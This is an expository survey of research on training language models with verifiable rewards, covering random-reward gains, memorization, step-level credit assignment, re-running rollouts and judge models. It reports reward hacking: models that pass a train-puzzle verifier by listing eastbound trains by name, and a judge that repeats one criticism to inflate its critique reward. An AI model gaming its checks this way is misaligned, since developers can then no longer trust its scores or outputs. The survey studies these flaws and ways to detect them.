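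Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside the model. As training on incorrect rewards continued, Qwen assigned higher probability to the answers to MATH-500 questions but lower probability to the full text. Llama assigned lower probability to both. The researchers then compared Qwen's internal activity before and after training, and traced the retrieval of memorized answers to layers 18 to 20.

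To test this, they put the untrained model's weights back into part of those three layers. They classed questions as leaked if the model had got them wrong before training and right afterward. Accuracy on the leaked MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%, but hardly changed on questions classed as stable. The untrained model scored 78% in the same test, so restoring its weights removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added.

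The definition of a leaked question is too broad, because it would also include a question that the model got right by switching to code or boxing its answer. The untrained model also scored 78% on questions it had supposedly failed, which is odd. Many of the original failures may have been due to bad luck or formatting problems.

Another of their tests better shows how much memorization matters. The researchers built a detector for leaked questions and weakened the suspected neurons only when it fired. The model still correctly answered 109 of the 128 questions it had learned to answer. On AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, the detector never fired and the scores didn't change, though the researchers had set its threshold to avoid false alarms. So this circuit was essential for about 15% of the new successes. Other parts of the model may also store memorized answers, but the test doesn't show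 that most of the gain came from memory.

The results on Minerva are also hard to explain by contamination. Yan and colleagues chose Minerva and MATH-500 because random and other uninformative rewards changed scores on them the most. But in Wu and colleagues' test, the model could complete only 0.4% of Minerva's questions.

### The strength of the model

Chen and colleagues propose instead that a model benefits from random rewards if it's already strong on the training questions. They start from the push that accurate rewards would give to the right answers in a group. With $c$ right answers among $G$ rollouts, and leaving out the division by the standard deviation, that push is

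$$\frac{c\,(G-c)}{G}$$

Random rewards give right answers no advantage on average, so the average loss from using them is the total advantage that accurate rewards would have given those answers. With 16 rollouts, the loss is 4 when eight answers are right, 3 when twelve are right and about 0.9 when fifteen are right. Chen and colleagues conclude that random rewards do less damage to stronger models.

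But the formula is symmetric, so it gives the same loss for a model with one right answer in 16 as for a model with fifteen. The loss is measured against training with accurate rewards, so a smaller loss doesn't mean that the model improved compared with no training. Chen and colleagues also prove that, once most answers are right, a growing share of the loss comes from right answers that go unrewarded rather than from wrong answers that are rewarded. That doesn't explain an improvement either.

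Their experiments are more persuasive. A Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 improved with random rewards, even though ordinary Llama models don't. In one example without clipping, its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then dropped sharply when training became unstable. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker model that may also have seen the test, didn't improve in the same way. On harder training questions from past AIME contests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated without improving much, while the imitation-trained Llama and the much larger QwQ-32B both gained.

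These results suggest that contamination isn't enough to produce a gain. They don't show that a gain can happen without it, because Chen and colleagues report signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1. Random rewards may not reliably help. Chen and colleagues cite Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent improvement, saw some models get worse, and attributed the reported gains partly to how researchers measured them.

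### The same coin tosses with different results

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided the contamination problem by generating new grade-school arithmetic problems. They used two checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMo-2-7B from its original training. One was saved at the end of the main stage, when the model had learned mostly from web pages, and the other was saved five billion tokens into the next stage, which used carefully selected material.

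Each checkpoint wrote a set of rollouts, and a coin toss decided the reward for each one. The researchers then trained both checkpoints on both sets, so that the two models learned from exactly the same text with exactly the same rewards. They ran each combination 16 times:

| Rollouts from | Model trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain | Best final accuracy | Mean gain without the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
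| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% | +0.2 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% | +0.4 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% | +2.3 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% | +11.7 |

The last column, which is calculated from the others, shows that the largest gain depended on one run. That run rose from 13.5% to 80%, while the other 15 runs in its row gained only about 0.4 points on average. The evidence for the later model's advantage is much stronger with the later checkpoint's rollouts, where the model gained 11.7 points even without its best run.

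Mao and colleagues argue that the quality of the rollouts can't explain this difference, because both models learned from the same ones. This counts against Chen and colleagues' formula, which depends only on how many rollouts are right. But it doesn't rule out the broader idea that stronger models benefit more, because the later checkpoint was also more accurate at the start.

When the models generated new rollouts during training, as they do in ordinary RLVR, the gain from random rewards depended heavily on which checkpoint training started from. The checkpoint from the end of the main stage gained an average of 79.5 points with accurate rewards, but only 4.3 with random ones. A checkpoint from five billion tokens later gained an average of 26.8 points with random rewards. Four of its eight random-reward runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have ended close to where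 they started, on average.

Even this result didn't hold consistently. Across twelve checkpoints from the second stage, the mean effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three. The best run looks good at many checkpoints, but picking it out requires the correct answers, which the random rewards didn't use.

The score also depended on the prompt. Mao and colleagues took another checkpoint, which started at 20.5%, and replaced the questions in its training prompts with random tokens. In some runs they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a separate line. The best of 32 such runs reached 68.5% on real problems. When the whole prompt was random tokens, the score stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

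A model can't learn to solve particular problems from prompts that contain none. But random updates can change how it responds to the instruction, such as how carefully it works or how it writes its answer. Mao and colleagues accept that the change may be this superficial. That would fit Qwen's response to the Latin text, where the model already had the ability but the prompt had kept it from using it.

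These explanations can each be partly true. Random rewards can only strengthen something the model already does, which might be a good method, a memorized answer or a tidy format. Clipping may make such habits become dominant more reliably. No single explanation accounts for all the results, and some of the gains are probably due to chance variation between runs.

### Using random rewards as a control

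Mao and colleagues prove that coin-toss rewards carry no information about which answers are right. Suppose someone replaces the answer key with nonsense but keeps the same coin tosses and random token choices. The model will produce the same rollouts, receive the same rewards and end up with the same parameters, because training never uses the key. Any improvement must therefore come from what the model had already learned, what the prompts contained, or how the algorithm works.

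So a higher score after RLVR doesn't show that the rewards taught the model to reason. Shao and colleagues went further in their revised 2026 abstract, writing that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The conference version of their paper, *Spurious Rewards*, recommends training a second copy of the model on uninformative rewards as a control and testing methods on several model families.

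Under the random-reward control, only 7.7 of the 29.1 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH-500 depended on accurate rewards. For OLMo-2 at the end of its main training stage, about 75 of 79.5 points did. The same method can look nearly useless or very effective depending on the model.

Subtracting one gain from the other is only a rough guide, because the two kinds of training may improve different things. With accurate rewards, Qwen's use of code rose at first, then fell as it got better at solving problems in words. With random rewards, its use of code kept rising. The two models may have reached some of the same right answers in different ways.

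The control also needs several runs, since luck in a single run could hide or exaggerate the benefit of accurate rewards. A format reward is a useful second control because it shows how much a model gains just from presenting its answers properly. New test questions help separate better reasoning from memorized answers. The main drawback is computing time, as each of Shao and colleagues' runs took about 24 hours on eight processors.

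Even when a model trained with correct rewards clearly outscores one trained with random rewards, the comparison shows only that tying rewards to correct answers mattered. It can't show whether the model learned to reason or learned a more reliable shortcut.

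## Crediting steps and re-running attempts

Outcome rewards would cause less trouble if developers could tell which parts of a rollout had produced the right answer. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, noted that every success follows from a vast number of internal decisions and asked, "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) quote him in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* because the question is still open for language models.

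*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) defines the credit assignment problem as measuring an action's influence on future rewards, which means separating skill from luck. GRPO does not do this within a rollout, where it gives every token the same advantage.

### What equal credit does

Equal credit reinforces an invalid step if the answer happens to be right, and it suppresses good steps if the answer is wrong. The good steps may suffer more often. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, examined a model that answers multiple-choice questions about videos. On one benchmark, 18.4% of its responses had correct reasoning but a wrong answer, and 2.5% had wrong reasoning but a right answer. (This is not the Huang team that studied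 how training settles on a single strategy.)

Over many rollouts, these mistakes cancel out, for the same reason Wen and colleagues' theorem holds. On average, a slip that doesn't affect the answer gets as much credit as blame, and one that lowers the chance of success gets more blame than credit.

But outcome noise can take many rollouts to average out. If one way of writing a step leads to the right answer 52% of the time and another 50%, the difference reaches two standard errors only after about 5,000 rollouts of each. Differences this small are typical. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) measured how individual steps changed a model's chance of solving competition problems and found that most steps made little or no difference.

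### Errors that keep earning rewards

Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, had Claude Opus 5.5 mark such local errors in the rewarded rollouts of a small Qwen model over its first 50 GRPO updates. The errors persisted throughout, with the marked passages containing between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens at each checkpoint they analyzed. Because these are counts rather than shares, they don't show how common the errors were.

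In one rollout printed in the paper, a larger Qwen model worked on a problem about distances in a right triangle. The model restated the problem in an unrequested table, broke off into garbled symbols and Korean, wrote the word "Daisy", then recovered and gave the correct answer, 100. As the only success in a group of eight, the rollout received an advantage of +2.65, and that full advantage was applied even to the word "Daisy".

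To isolate the effect of equal credit, Lou and colleagues built an artificial task without language. At each step, a program chooses one of 100,000 actions, only a few of which earn a point. One training method credited every step with the whole sequence's total, as GRPO does, and the other credited each step with only the points it earned. Crediting steps separately worked better in every setting, and its lead grew when sequences were longer, good actions were rarer or groups were smaller.

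Each step has less effect on the advantage in a longer sequence. If each step earns its point half the time, turning one bad step into a good one raises the sequence's normalized advantage by 0.63 when there are ten steps but by only 0.2 when there are a hundred. The rest of the advantage comes from the other steps. The artificial task also supplies a correct score for every step, unlike a mathematics problem.

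### Giving rare tokens less credit

Without step scores, Lou and colleagues use the model's own surprise as a stand-in. Their method compares the probability $p$ of each token with a threshold that depends on the entropy $H$ of the model's prediction at that point. With their setting of $\alpha = 0.01$, their rule amounts to

$$\tau = \alpha\, e^{-H}, \qquad w = 1 - \lambda\left(1 - \frac{p}{\tau}\right) \text{ if } p < \tau$$

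The software multiplies a positive advantage by $w$, and tokens above the threshold keep full credit. With $\lambda = 0.9$, even the strangest token keeps a tenth of its credit:

| The model's prediction | Threshold | Probability of the token it wrote | Credit kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly certain of another token | 1% | 0.2% | 28% |
| Nearly certain of another token | 1% | 0.01% | 11% |
| Evenly split among ten tokens | 0.1% | 0.2% | 100% |

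A token with a probability of 0.2% is suspicious when the model gave most of the probability to another token, but it may be useful exploration when the probability was spread across many tokens. Lou and colleagues leave the penalties in failed rollouts unchanged.

The weighting affected only about 2% of the tokens in rewarded rollouts, but it raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks by 2.2 to 3.2 points over GRPO in four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. In the smallest model, accuracy was 31.7% with the weighting and 27.0% when randomly chosen tokens lost the same amounts of credit, so it matters which tokens lose credit. With twice as much training, GRPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 leveled off and then fell, while the weighted version kept improving.

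However, rarity is only a proxy for error. The tokens flagged as rare in the printed examples are mostly stray words and broken formatting. A model that habitually generalizes from three cases gives that step high probability, so the flaw would keep full credit. The gains may therefore come mainly from cleaner text and steadier training, which are useful but have little to do with lucky reasoning.

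Failed rollouts present the opposite problem. *ACPO* (Xie, You and colleagues, 2026) pairs right and wrong solutions to the same AIME questions and marks the first real mistake in each wrong one. The model was about equally uncertain in both solutions before the mistake, but much more uncertain afterward in the wrong one. A method that mostly penalizes uncertain tokens would therefore penalize the tokens after the mistake more than the mistake itself. *ACPO* penalizes confident tokens more instead, and reports higher scores in mathematics and programming. But a model is also confident about most of its correct arithmetic, so this method penalizes that too.

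### How much is half a solution worth?

Neither kind of weighting can turn credit into blame within a successful rollout. That requires an estimate of what each step contributed, and the usual measure is the value of the partial solution. This is the chance that the model will reach the right answer if it continues from that point. If $V_t$ is the value after step $t$, the step's credit is

$$A_t = V_t - V_{t-1}$$

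Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving a problem. It starts well, takes a wrong turn that leaves it with four candidate answers, and picks the right one by luck. Equal credit, leaving out the division by the standard deviation, is the reward minus the starting chance:

| Step | Value before | Value after | Credit by value | Equal credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the problem correctly | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 | +0.60 |
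| Takes a wrong turn | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.35 | +0.60 |
| Guesses right | 0.25 | 1.00 | +0.75 | +0.60 |

The wrong turn now gets a penalty even though the rollout succeeded, and the steps before the guess no longer get credit for the lucky result. The correct guess still gets a large reward, but a wrong guess would get −0.25 and is three times as likely, so the average reward for guessing is zero.

The values are hard to estimate. PPO uses its second network to estimate them, but Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the network does this badly. They sampled five possible next steps from the same point, estimated the true value of each from 256 continuations, and checked whether the network ranked the best one first. For most of the training run, it did little better than picking at random.

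The alternative, VinePPO, estimates the value of an unfinished solution by sampling nine continuations from the model and taking the share that end in the right answer. In tests on MATH and GSM8K with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, it beat both PPO and GRPO. Each round of training took up to five times as long as with PPO for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger one. But VinePPO needed far fewer rounds, so it matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time for the smaller model and two thirds for the larger one.

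*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) warns against treating the share of continuations that succeed as a step's true value. With nine continuations and a true value of 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of 0.17, which is larger than the effect of most steps. These errors cancel over many steps, so they slow training but don't misdirect it. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) adds that feeding the text back in may not exactly restore the state in which the model wrote it, so developers should measure how much repeated runs differ.

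A more basic limit is that a step's value depends on which model finishes the solution. *SCAN* (2025) points out that the continuations measure whether that model can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is correct. A weak model may fail from a correct step. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) notes that a model that checks its work may recover from a wrong step, which makes the step look correct. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64, which passes the re-run test, would get the highest possible value.

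The practical obstacle is the amount of computation required. *Beyond the First Error* labeled almost a million steps with eight continuations each, which took about 23,000 hours of processor time. If a rollout has 50 steps of equal length, nine continuations from each would produce about 225 times as much text as the rollout itself. That is tolerable for a grade-school problem but not for reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of tokens. *TPPO* (2026) returns to a learned value network and tries to train a better one, which would avoid the extra sampling.

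### Subtracting luck after the fact

Mesnard and colleagues instead use information learned after the fact to revise the expected result. In their example, Alice, who is new in town, joins a soccer game and plays poorly, but her team wins because her teammate Megan is excellent. Ordinary reinforcement learning would encourage everything Alice did. Say a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. Without knowing Megan, Alice would give her team an even chance of winning and expect an average result of 0, so each of her actions gets an advantage of +1. If she learns after the game that teams with Megan win 95% of the time, the expected result rises to +0.9 and her advantage shrinks to +0.1.

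They prove that subtracting such a hindsight expectation keeps the updates right on average and never makes the estimated advantages noisier, if the information doesn't depend on the agent's action. Alice can correct for Megan's skill, but not for a goal that resulted from her own pass.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) tests a later version of the idea on a task with a skill branch and a luck branch. On the skill branch, a correct action at the last of 100 steps earns a point. On the luck branch, a coin toss near the start decides the reward. The skill branch yields about twice as much reward, but agents trained with methods that can't trace a reward back over 100 steps end up choosing the luck branch. The new method outperformed the others when the researchers added heavy noise to the rewards.

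Trade-R1 makes a simple correction of this kind when it subtracts a market index from its returns, since the model can't influence the index. A mathematics question has no outside event to subtract, because the luck comes from the model's own choice of tokens.

*Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies hindsight to language models in a different way. (This isn't the Chen team that studied random rewards.) After a rollout ends, the software shows the model the rest of the rollout and the verdict, and measures how much this changes the model's prediction for each earlier token. Tokens whose predictions change more get more of the credit or blame. With one rollout per question instead of eight, an eight-billion-parameter model trained 1.2 to 2.3 times as fast as with GRPO. Accuracy was higher in mathematics but lower in programming and household tasks, with only one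 run of each. The method never turns credit into blame, so it can't penalize a wrong step in a lucky rollout.

### Re-running the last tenth

Qian and colleagues at NVIDIA looked for a cheaper way to use continuations. Their double-rollout method estimates the value of each rollout at only one point, near the end:

1. The model writes 16 rollouts for each question, as in ordinary GRPO.
2. The software cuts each one off after 90% of its reasoning.
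3. The model finishes each shortened rollout eight times.
4. The verifier grades the eight answers, and their average replaces the rollout's original reward.
5. GRPO calculates advantages from these averages.
6. If a rollout now has a positive advantage but originally ended in a wrong answer, the software replaces it with one of its correct continuations.

A group of four rollouts shows the difference:

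| Original answer | Right continuations | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage after re-running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 8 of 8 | +1.00 | +1.26 |
| Right | 2 of 8 | +1.00 | −0.63 |
| Wrong | 6 of 8 | −1.00 | +0.63 |
| Wrong | 0 of 8 | −1.00 | −1.26 |

The second rollout was probably a lucky guess, and training now discourages it even though its answer is right. Qian and colleagues leave such rollouts as they are because they want to discourage premature guessing. The third rollout was probably sound until the end, so the model learns from a version with a better ending.

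Eight continuations, each with a tenth of the reasoning in a full rollout, together produce somewhat less reasoning than one full rollout. Counting the answers as well, the method roughly doubles the compute used for sampling. Estimating values at every step, as VinePPO does, would take far more.

Before training, Qian and colleagues used the same procedure to measure how far right answers can be trusted. They re-ran rollouts from two 30-billion-parameter models on competition-style problems. Short, correct rollouts on hard problems were the least reliable, with continuations that were right only 74% of the time on average. If developers gave a bonus for short right answers to make models reason more briefly, it would go disproportionately to the rollouts most likely to have been lucky.

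Qian and colleagues conclude that training on these rollouts teaches the model low-quality reasoning, but the 74% average alone doesn't establish that. If every rollout had a 74% chance of success, none would be a lucky guess, meaning one that would usually fail on a second try. If some were certain to succeed and the rest had a one-in-four chance, about 35% would be lucky guesses.

### Results on AIME 2026

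The clearest gains came from Nemotron-3-Nano, one of the two models, trained on the DAPO problem set:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 88.3% | 89.6% |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts per question | 91.7% | 89.2% | 91.5% |
| GRPO, 128 rollouts per question | 90.8% | 89.0% | 91.9% |
| Double-rollout | 92.1% | 93.8% | 95.4% |

For the Qwen model, the gain over GRPO on AIME 2026 was only one point, from 89.0% to 90.0%. For both models, the method had the best combined score on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, but not the best score on every version. In three of the four comparisons, it peaked after 16 to 30 training steps, while GRPO needed 44 or 45, which offsets much of the extra computation.

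The scores are somewhat inflated because Qian and colleagues saved many checkpoints and reported the one with the highest total on the same three tests. They chose the GRPO checkpoint the same way, but picking the best checkpoint helps most when scores fluctuate a lot. The gap between 95.4% and 91.5% is only about one question. The larger gap on AIME 2025 makes chance alone a less likely explanation, though repeated runs with checkpoints chosen on other questions would be much better evidence.

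The researchers also varied how much of the reasoning they kept:

| Reasoning kept | AIME 2026 | Average of the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | Worse than no training | Worse than no training |
| 50% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| 75% | 93.8% | 92.6% |
| 90% | 95.4% | 93.8% |
| 99% | 90.6% | 91.4% |

If none of a rollout is kept, the eight continuations measure only how hard the question is. All 16 rollouts then have the same true value, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns the random differences between them into full-sized updates, much as it does with coin-toss rewards. If 99% is kept, the text often already contains the answer, and the continuations repeat it. Between these extremes, where the rollout is cut makes little difference.

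Using more than two continuations per rollout made little difference. The score on AIME 2026 was 94.6% with two, 95.4% with eight and 95.2% with sixteen.

### Why 128 rollouts didn't do the same job

Sixteen rollouts with eight continuations each produce 128 graded answers per question. GRPO with 128 separate rollouts produces the same number, but it barely improved on ordinary GRPO despite using about eight times as much compute.

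Separate rollouts show how often the model solves the question, but each piece of reasoning still gets its reward from a single ending. Suppose 40 of the 128 rollouts end in a one-in-four guess. About ten of them are right and get a positive advantage on every token, while the other thirty get a negative one, even though their reasoning may be equally poor. If the software instead re-ran the ending of each one eight times and averaged the results, nearly all 40 would get a reward close to 0.25.

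This doesn't fully explain the result. Statistically, 128 separate rollouts should give at least as accurate an average update, because the extra rollouts should also cancel luck on average and they cover more ways of solving the problem. Part of the double-rollout method's advantage may come from replacing wrong endings with right ones, which ordinary GRPO never does. Qian and colleagues say this replacement helps.

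### Letting another model finish

A model that has memorized an answer can finish its own partial solution correctly even when the reasoning is bad. *Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) has a different, smaller model finish the solution instead. It cuts each rollout at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length, has the smaller model complete it once, and rewards the original model mainly for whether the smaller model gets the right answer.

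They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,000 mathematics problems, with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model as the finisher. Compared with ordinary RLVR, average accuracy rose from 76.2% to 77.0% on MATH-500 and from 11.6% to 14.8% on AIME 2024. The gains were mostly larger when the model answered each question many times and the most common answer counted. With 64 attempts, accuracy on the AMC rose from 61.7% to 67.5%. (The paper's abstract gives a gain of 3.6 points on MATH-500 with 64 attempts, but in the results that is the gain with 16, and the gain with 64 is 2.0.)

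Having a second model finish the solution makes shortcuts that work only for the first model less useful, because the reasoning has to help the second model too. But two models from the same family may have memorized the same answers, and in earlier tests Qwen2.5 models could complete many MATH-500 questions from memory. Using a second model from another family would be a stricter test.

### Three right answers in a row

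For multiple-choice questions, a simpler check is to ask the question several times with the options in a different order and give a reward only if every answer is right. Suppose the attempts are independent and each method has a fixed success rate:

| Method | Right once | Right three times | Right five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guess among four options | 25% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Shortcut that works 80% of the time | 80% | 51% | 33% |
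| Sound method that works 90% of the time | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| Shortcut that works 95% of the time | 95% | 86% | 77% |

Three attempts nearly eliminate blind guessing, but the 80% shortcut still passes half the time, and the 95% shortcut passes more often than the sound method. Adding attempts only increases the advantage of the most reliable method.

Re-running attempts can make matters worse, because it reduces the role of chance without distinguishing a shortcut from sound reasoning. In the earlier example, an honest method was right 40% of the time and a shortcut 60%, so the shortcut earned one and a half times as many rewards. If a reward required three right answers, the honest method would earn it 6.4% of the time and the shortcut 21.6%, more than three times as often.

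Shuffling the answer options defeats the shortcut of preferring particular letters. It would not have stopped the model that picked a car engine because the other options belonged in a kitchen, since the engine is the odd one out in any order.

### Training with shuffled options

Huang and colleagues trained a model with a check like this. After it answers a question, the software shuffles the options, supplies the same reasoning again, and asks only for a new answer. If the reasoning supports the answer, the model should pick the same option under its new letter. Counting one point for a right first answer, and leaving out small rewards for format and length, their best settings give:

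| First answer | Answer after shuffling | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2.0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.9 |
| Wrong | The same wrong option | 0.3 |
| Wrong | A different wrong option | 0 |

A right answer that changes to a wrong one after shuffling loses only a tenth of a point. Rewards for failed rollouts change more, because reasoning that leads to the right answer on the second try gets most of a point. That may be the more useful correction, since this kind of model often reasoned well and then chose the wrong letter.

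Average accuracy was 2.2 points higher than with GRPO on three video benchmarks and 1.5 points higher on two mathematics benchmarks with images. On MMVU, a video benchmark, the model kept its answer 74.6% of the time after the options were shuffled, up from 49.8%. Part of this increase probably comes from how the model words its conclusions, because reasoning that ends in "the answer is (C)" becomes wrong when the letters move. Huang and colleagues chose the reward settings by their scores on MMVU, where accuracy also improved most, so the accuracy gain on that benchmark is probably inflated. The check added 24% to training time.

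### Checks that change the question

A stronger check changes the question so that the answer should change predictably. In *The Art of Interrogation*, Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether one object in a picture was to the left of another, then mirrored the picture and asked again, which should reverse the answer. The check needs no answer key, so they trained a model on consistency alone.

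A model that guesses yes or no at random would be consistent half the time. To avoid rewarding this, the software collects several answers to each version and pairs them to produce as many contradictions as possible. With $K$ answers to each version, random guessing then scores only about $1/\sqrt{\pi K}$ on average, which is 0.14 rather than 0.5 when $K$ is 16. A model that always answers consistently still gets a full score, because no pairing can produce a contradiction.

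On four kinds of spatial question, models trained this way were almost as accurate as models trained with correct answers. The method relies on the model already being right more often than wrong, since a model that always confused left and right would also be perfectly consistent.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) checks whether models list a puzzle's answers instead of finding the rule behind them. Each puzzle describes several trains, including which ones travel east. The model has to find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car." An ordinary verifier tests whether the rule sorts the trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. GPT-5 did this on 4 of 1,000 puzzles, and the smaller GPT-5 nano on 368.

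The fix was to rename all the trains and cars before testing the rule, so that a real rule still works but a list of names fails. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, one with each verifier, and measured the rewards both verifiers would have given. For the copy trained with the ordinary verifier, the two rewards separated about halfway through the run and ended about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale, because the model had learned to list names. For the copy trained with the renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero.

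This worked with almost no extra computation, since the software tests the same output again instead of sampling a new one. But the researchers knew which shortcut they wanted to block, and they changed the detail it depended on. Renaming wouldn't stop a model from assuming that four roots of a polynomial are equal, because that assumption doesn't depend on any name.

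## Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Re-running an attempt can't expose a wrong method that gives the right answer every time, such as crossing out the sixes in 16/64. A judge model that reads the solution might detect it. Trade-R1 used one to compare stock picks with the news, and several teams have built them for mathematics. Their designs differ in what the judge checks for and in whether its verdict replaces the answer check or adds to it.

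### Training a judge to find the first mistake

Ding and colleagues wanted a judge that could read every solution with a right answer during training. Qwen3-32B was accurate enough but too slow, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct flagged too many sound solutions, so they trained the small model on the large one's judgments. Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters wrote solutions, and Qwen3-32B checked each one with a right answer three times to find the first invalid step. The team kept only the solutions for which all three results agreed.

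A judge that only has to say "sound" or "flawed" can also be right by luck, so its reward also depended on where it located the error. A correct verdict earned 1 and an incorrect one earned −1. If the judge correctly called a solution flawed but named the wrong step, it lost a fraction of a point. In a ten-step solution that first went wrong at step 4, naming step 4 earned 1 and naming step 9 earned 0.5.

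After this training, the small judge caught 91.4% of the flawed solutions in a test set, and 87.5% of the solutions it flagged were flawed. Both figures are slightly better than Qwen3-32B's. About one in eight flagged solutions is still sound and loses part of its reward.

Judges can also game the rewards they learn from. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a judge that learned to repeat the same criticism, which raised the reward for its critiques while the reward for its verdicts fell.

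### A penalty that changes sign

With this judge in place, Ding and colleagues gave sound right answers a reward of 1, flawed right answers 0 and wrong answers −1. Because GRPO compares each rollout with its group, a reward of 0 can count as good or bad. These are the advantages in two groups of eight:

| | 2 sound, 2 flawed, 4 wrong | 4 sound, 2 flawed, 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Group's mean reward | −0.25 | +0.25 |
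| Each sound solution | +1.51 | +0.90 |
| Each flawed positive | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Each wrong answer | −0.90 | −1.51 |

Under the ordinary outcome reward, the flawed positives would get +1.00 in the first group and +0.58 in the second. With the penalty, training reinforces flawed positives only while wrong answers outnumber sound solutions. Ding and colleagues designed the penalty this way because they think flawed solutions help a weak model but hold back a stronger one.

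The penalty has no effect in a group without any sound solutions. If one flawed rollout reaches the right answer and the other seven don't, the rewards are 0 and −1, and the correct rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as without a judge. So a lucky guess on a very hard question still gets the largest possible advantage. Such groups may be common early in training, when sound solutions are rare.

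Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with and without the penalty. Accuracy rose on all six benchmarks they list, by 3.8 points on average. They also measured the flawed share of right answers on three of them, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions:

| | Accuracy, outcome reward | Accuracy, with penalty | Flawed share, outcome reward | Flawed share, with penalty |
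|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

The gain on each AIME is about one question. The penalty barely reduced flawed reasoning on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because the training problems were all in mathematics and had whole-number answers, where a guess is rarely right.

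Qwen3-32B both labeled the judge's training data and measured how often right answers had flawed reasoning, so the trained model may have learned to write reasoning that Qwen3-32B in particular rates as sound. As a check, people read 20 right answers from each model on each test. They found flawed reasoning in 15 of 60 from the ordinary model and 9 of 60 from the one trained with the penalty. The model trained with the penalty again had fewer flawed answers, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

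A harsher penalty worked better still. In a smaller model, the team varied the reward for a flawed positive:

| Reward for a flawed positive | Sound solutions per wrong answer at which the advantage turns negative | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | Never | 32.1 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 34.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 36.8 |
| −1/3 | 0.5 | 39.6 |

This fits poorly with the idea that flawed solutions help the model learn better ones. If the model needed them, discouraging them earlier should at some point have lowered the score, but the score was still rising at the harshest setting in this comparison.

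### A scoring guide for each question

Mang and colleagues gave their judge a ten-point rubric for every training question, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each rubric lists what a complete solution must establish without requiring a particular method. In the example the team gave Gemini to follow, the task is to prove that four points form a square. A solution earns 1 point for a clear strategy, 6 for proving the necessary properties, and 3 for drawing the conclusion properly. Proving only that the four sides are equal doesn't earn full marks, because a rhombus also has four equal sides.

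Gemini then scored many solutions against these rubrics, and the team trained a four-billion-parameter judge to reproduce the scores. During policy training, the judge's score divided by ten replaced the answer check.

Under this scoring, a lone lucky guess can get a negative advantage, which the first-error penalty could never give it. This happens if, for example, the guess scores 2 out of 10 while the seven wrong attempts average 4 because some of them reason well. The drawback is that the scores depend on the judge. Of the right answers to which it gave full marks, 17.6% still had flawed reasoning.

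On AIME 2024, verified pass@1,024 rose from 26.7% with outcome rewards to 62.6% with rubric rewards, or from about 8 of the 30 questions to about 19. The kinds of flaw also changed:

| Type of flaw | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

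Miracle steps fell by 71%, while harmless slips became more common. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase to longer solutions, which offer more chances to make a small mistake.

In one problem, a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2, and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The outcome-trained model counted steps as rounds, so it undid only two rounds instead of six. It still got the right answer because every two rounds return the point to its starting place. The rubric-trained model found that two rounds cancel and used this to solve the problem, but made a small arithmetic slip while double-checking. A strict annotator would mark both solutions as flawed, but only the second shows a correct understanding of the problem.

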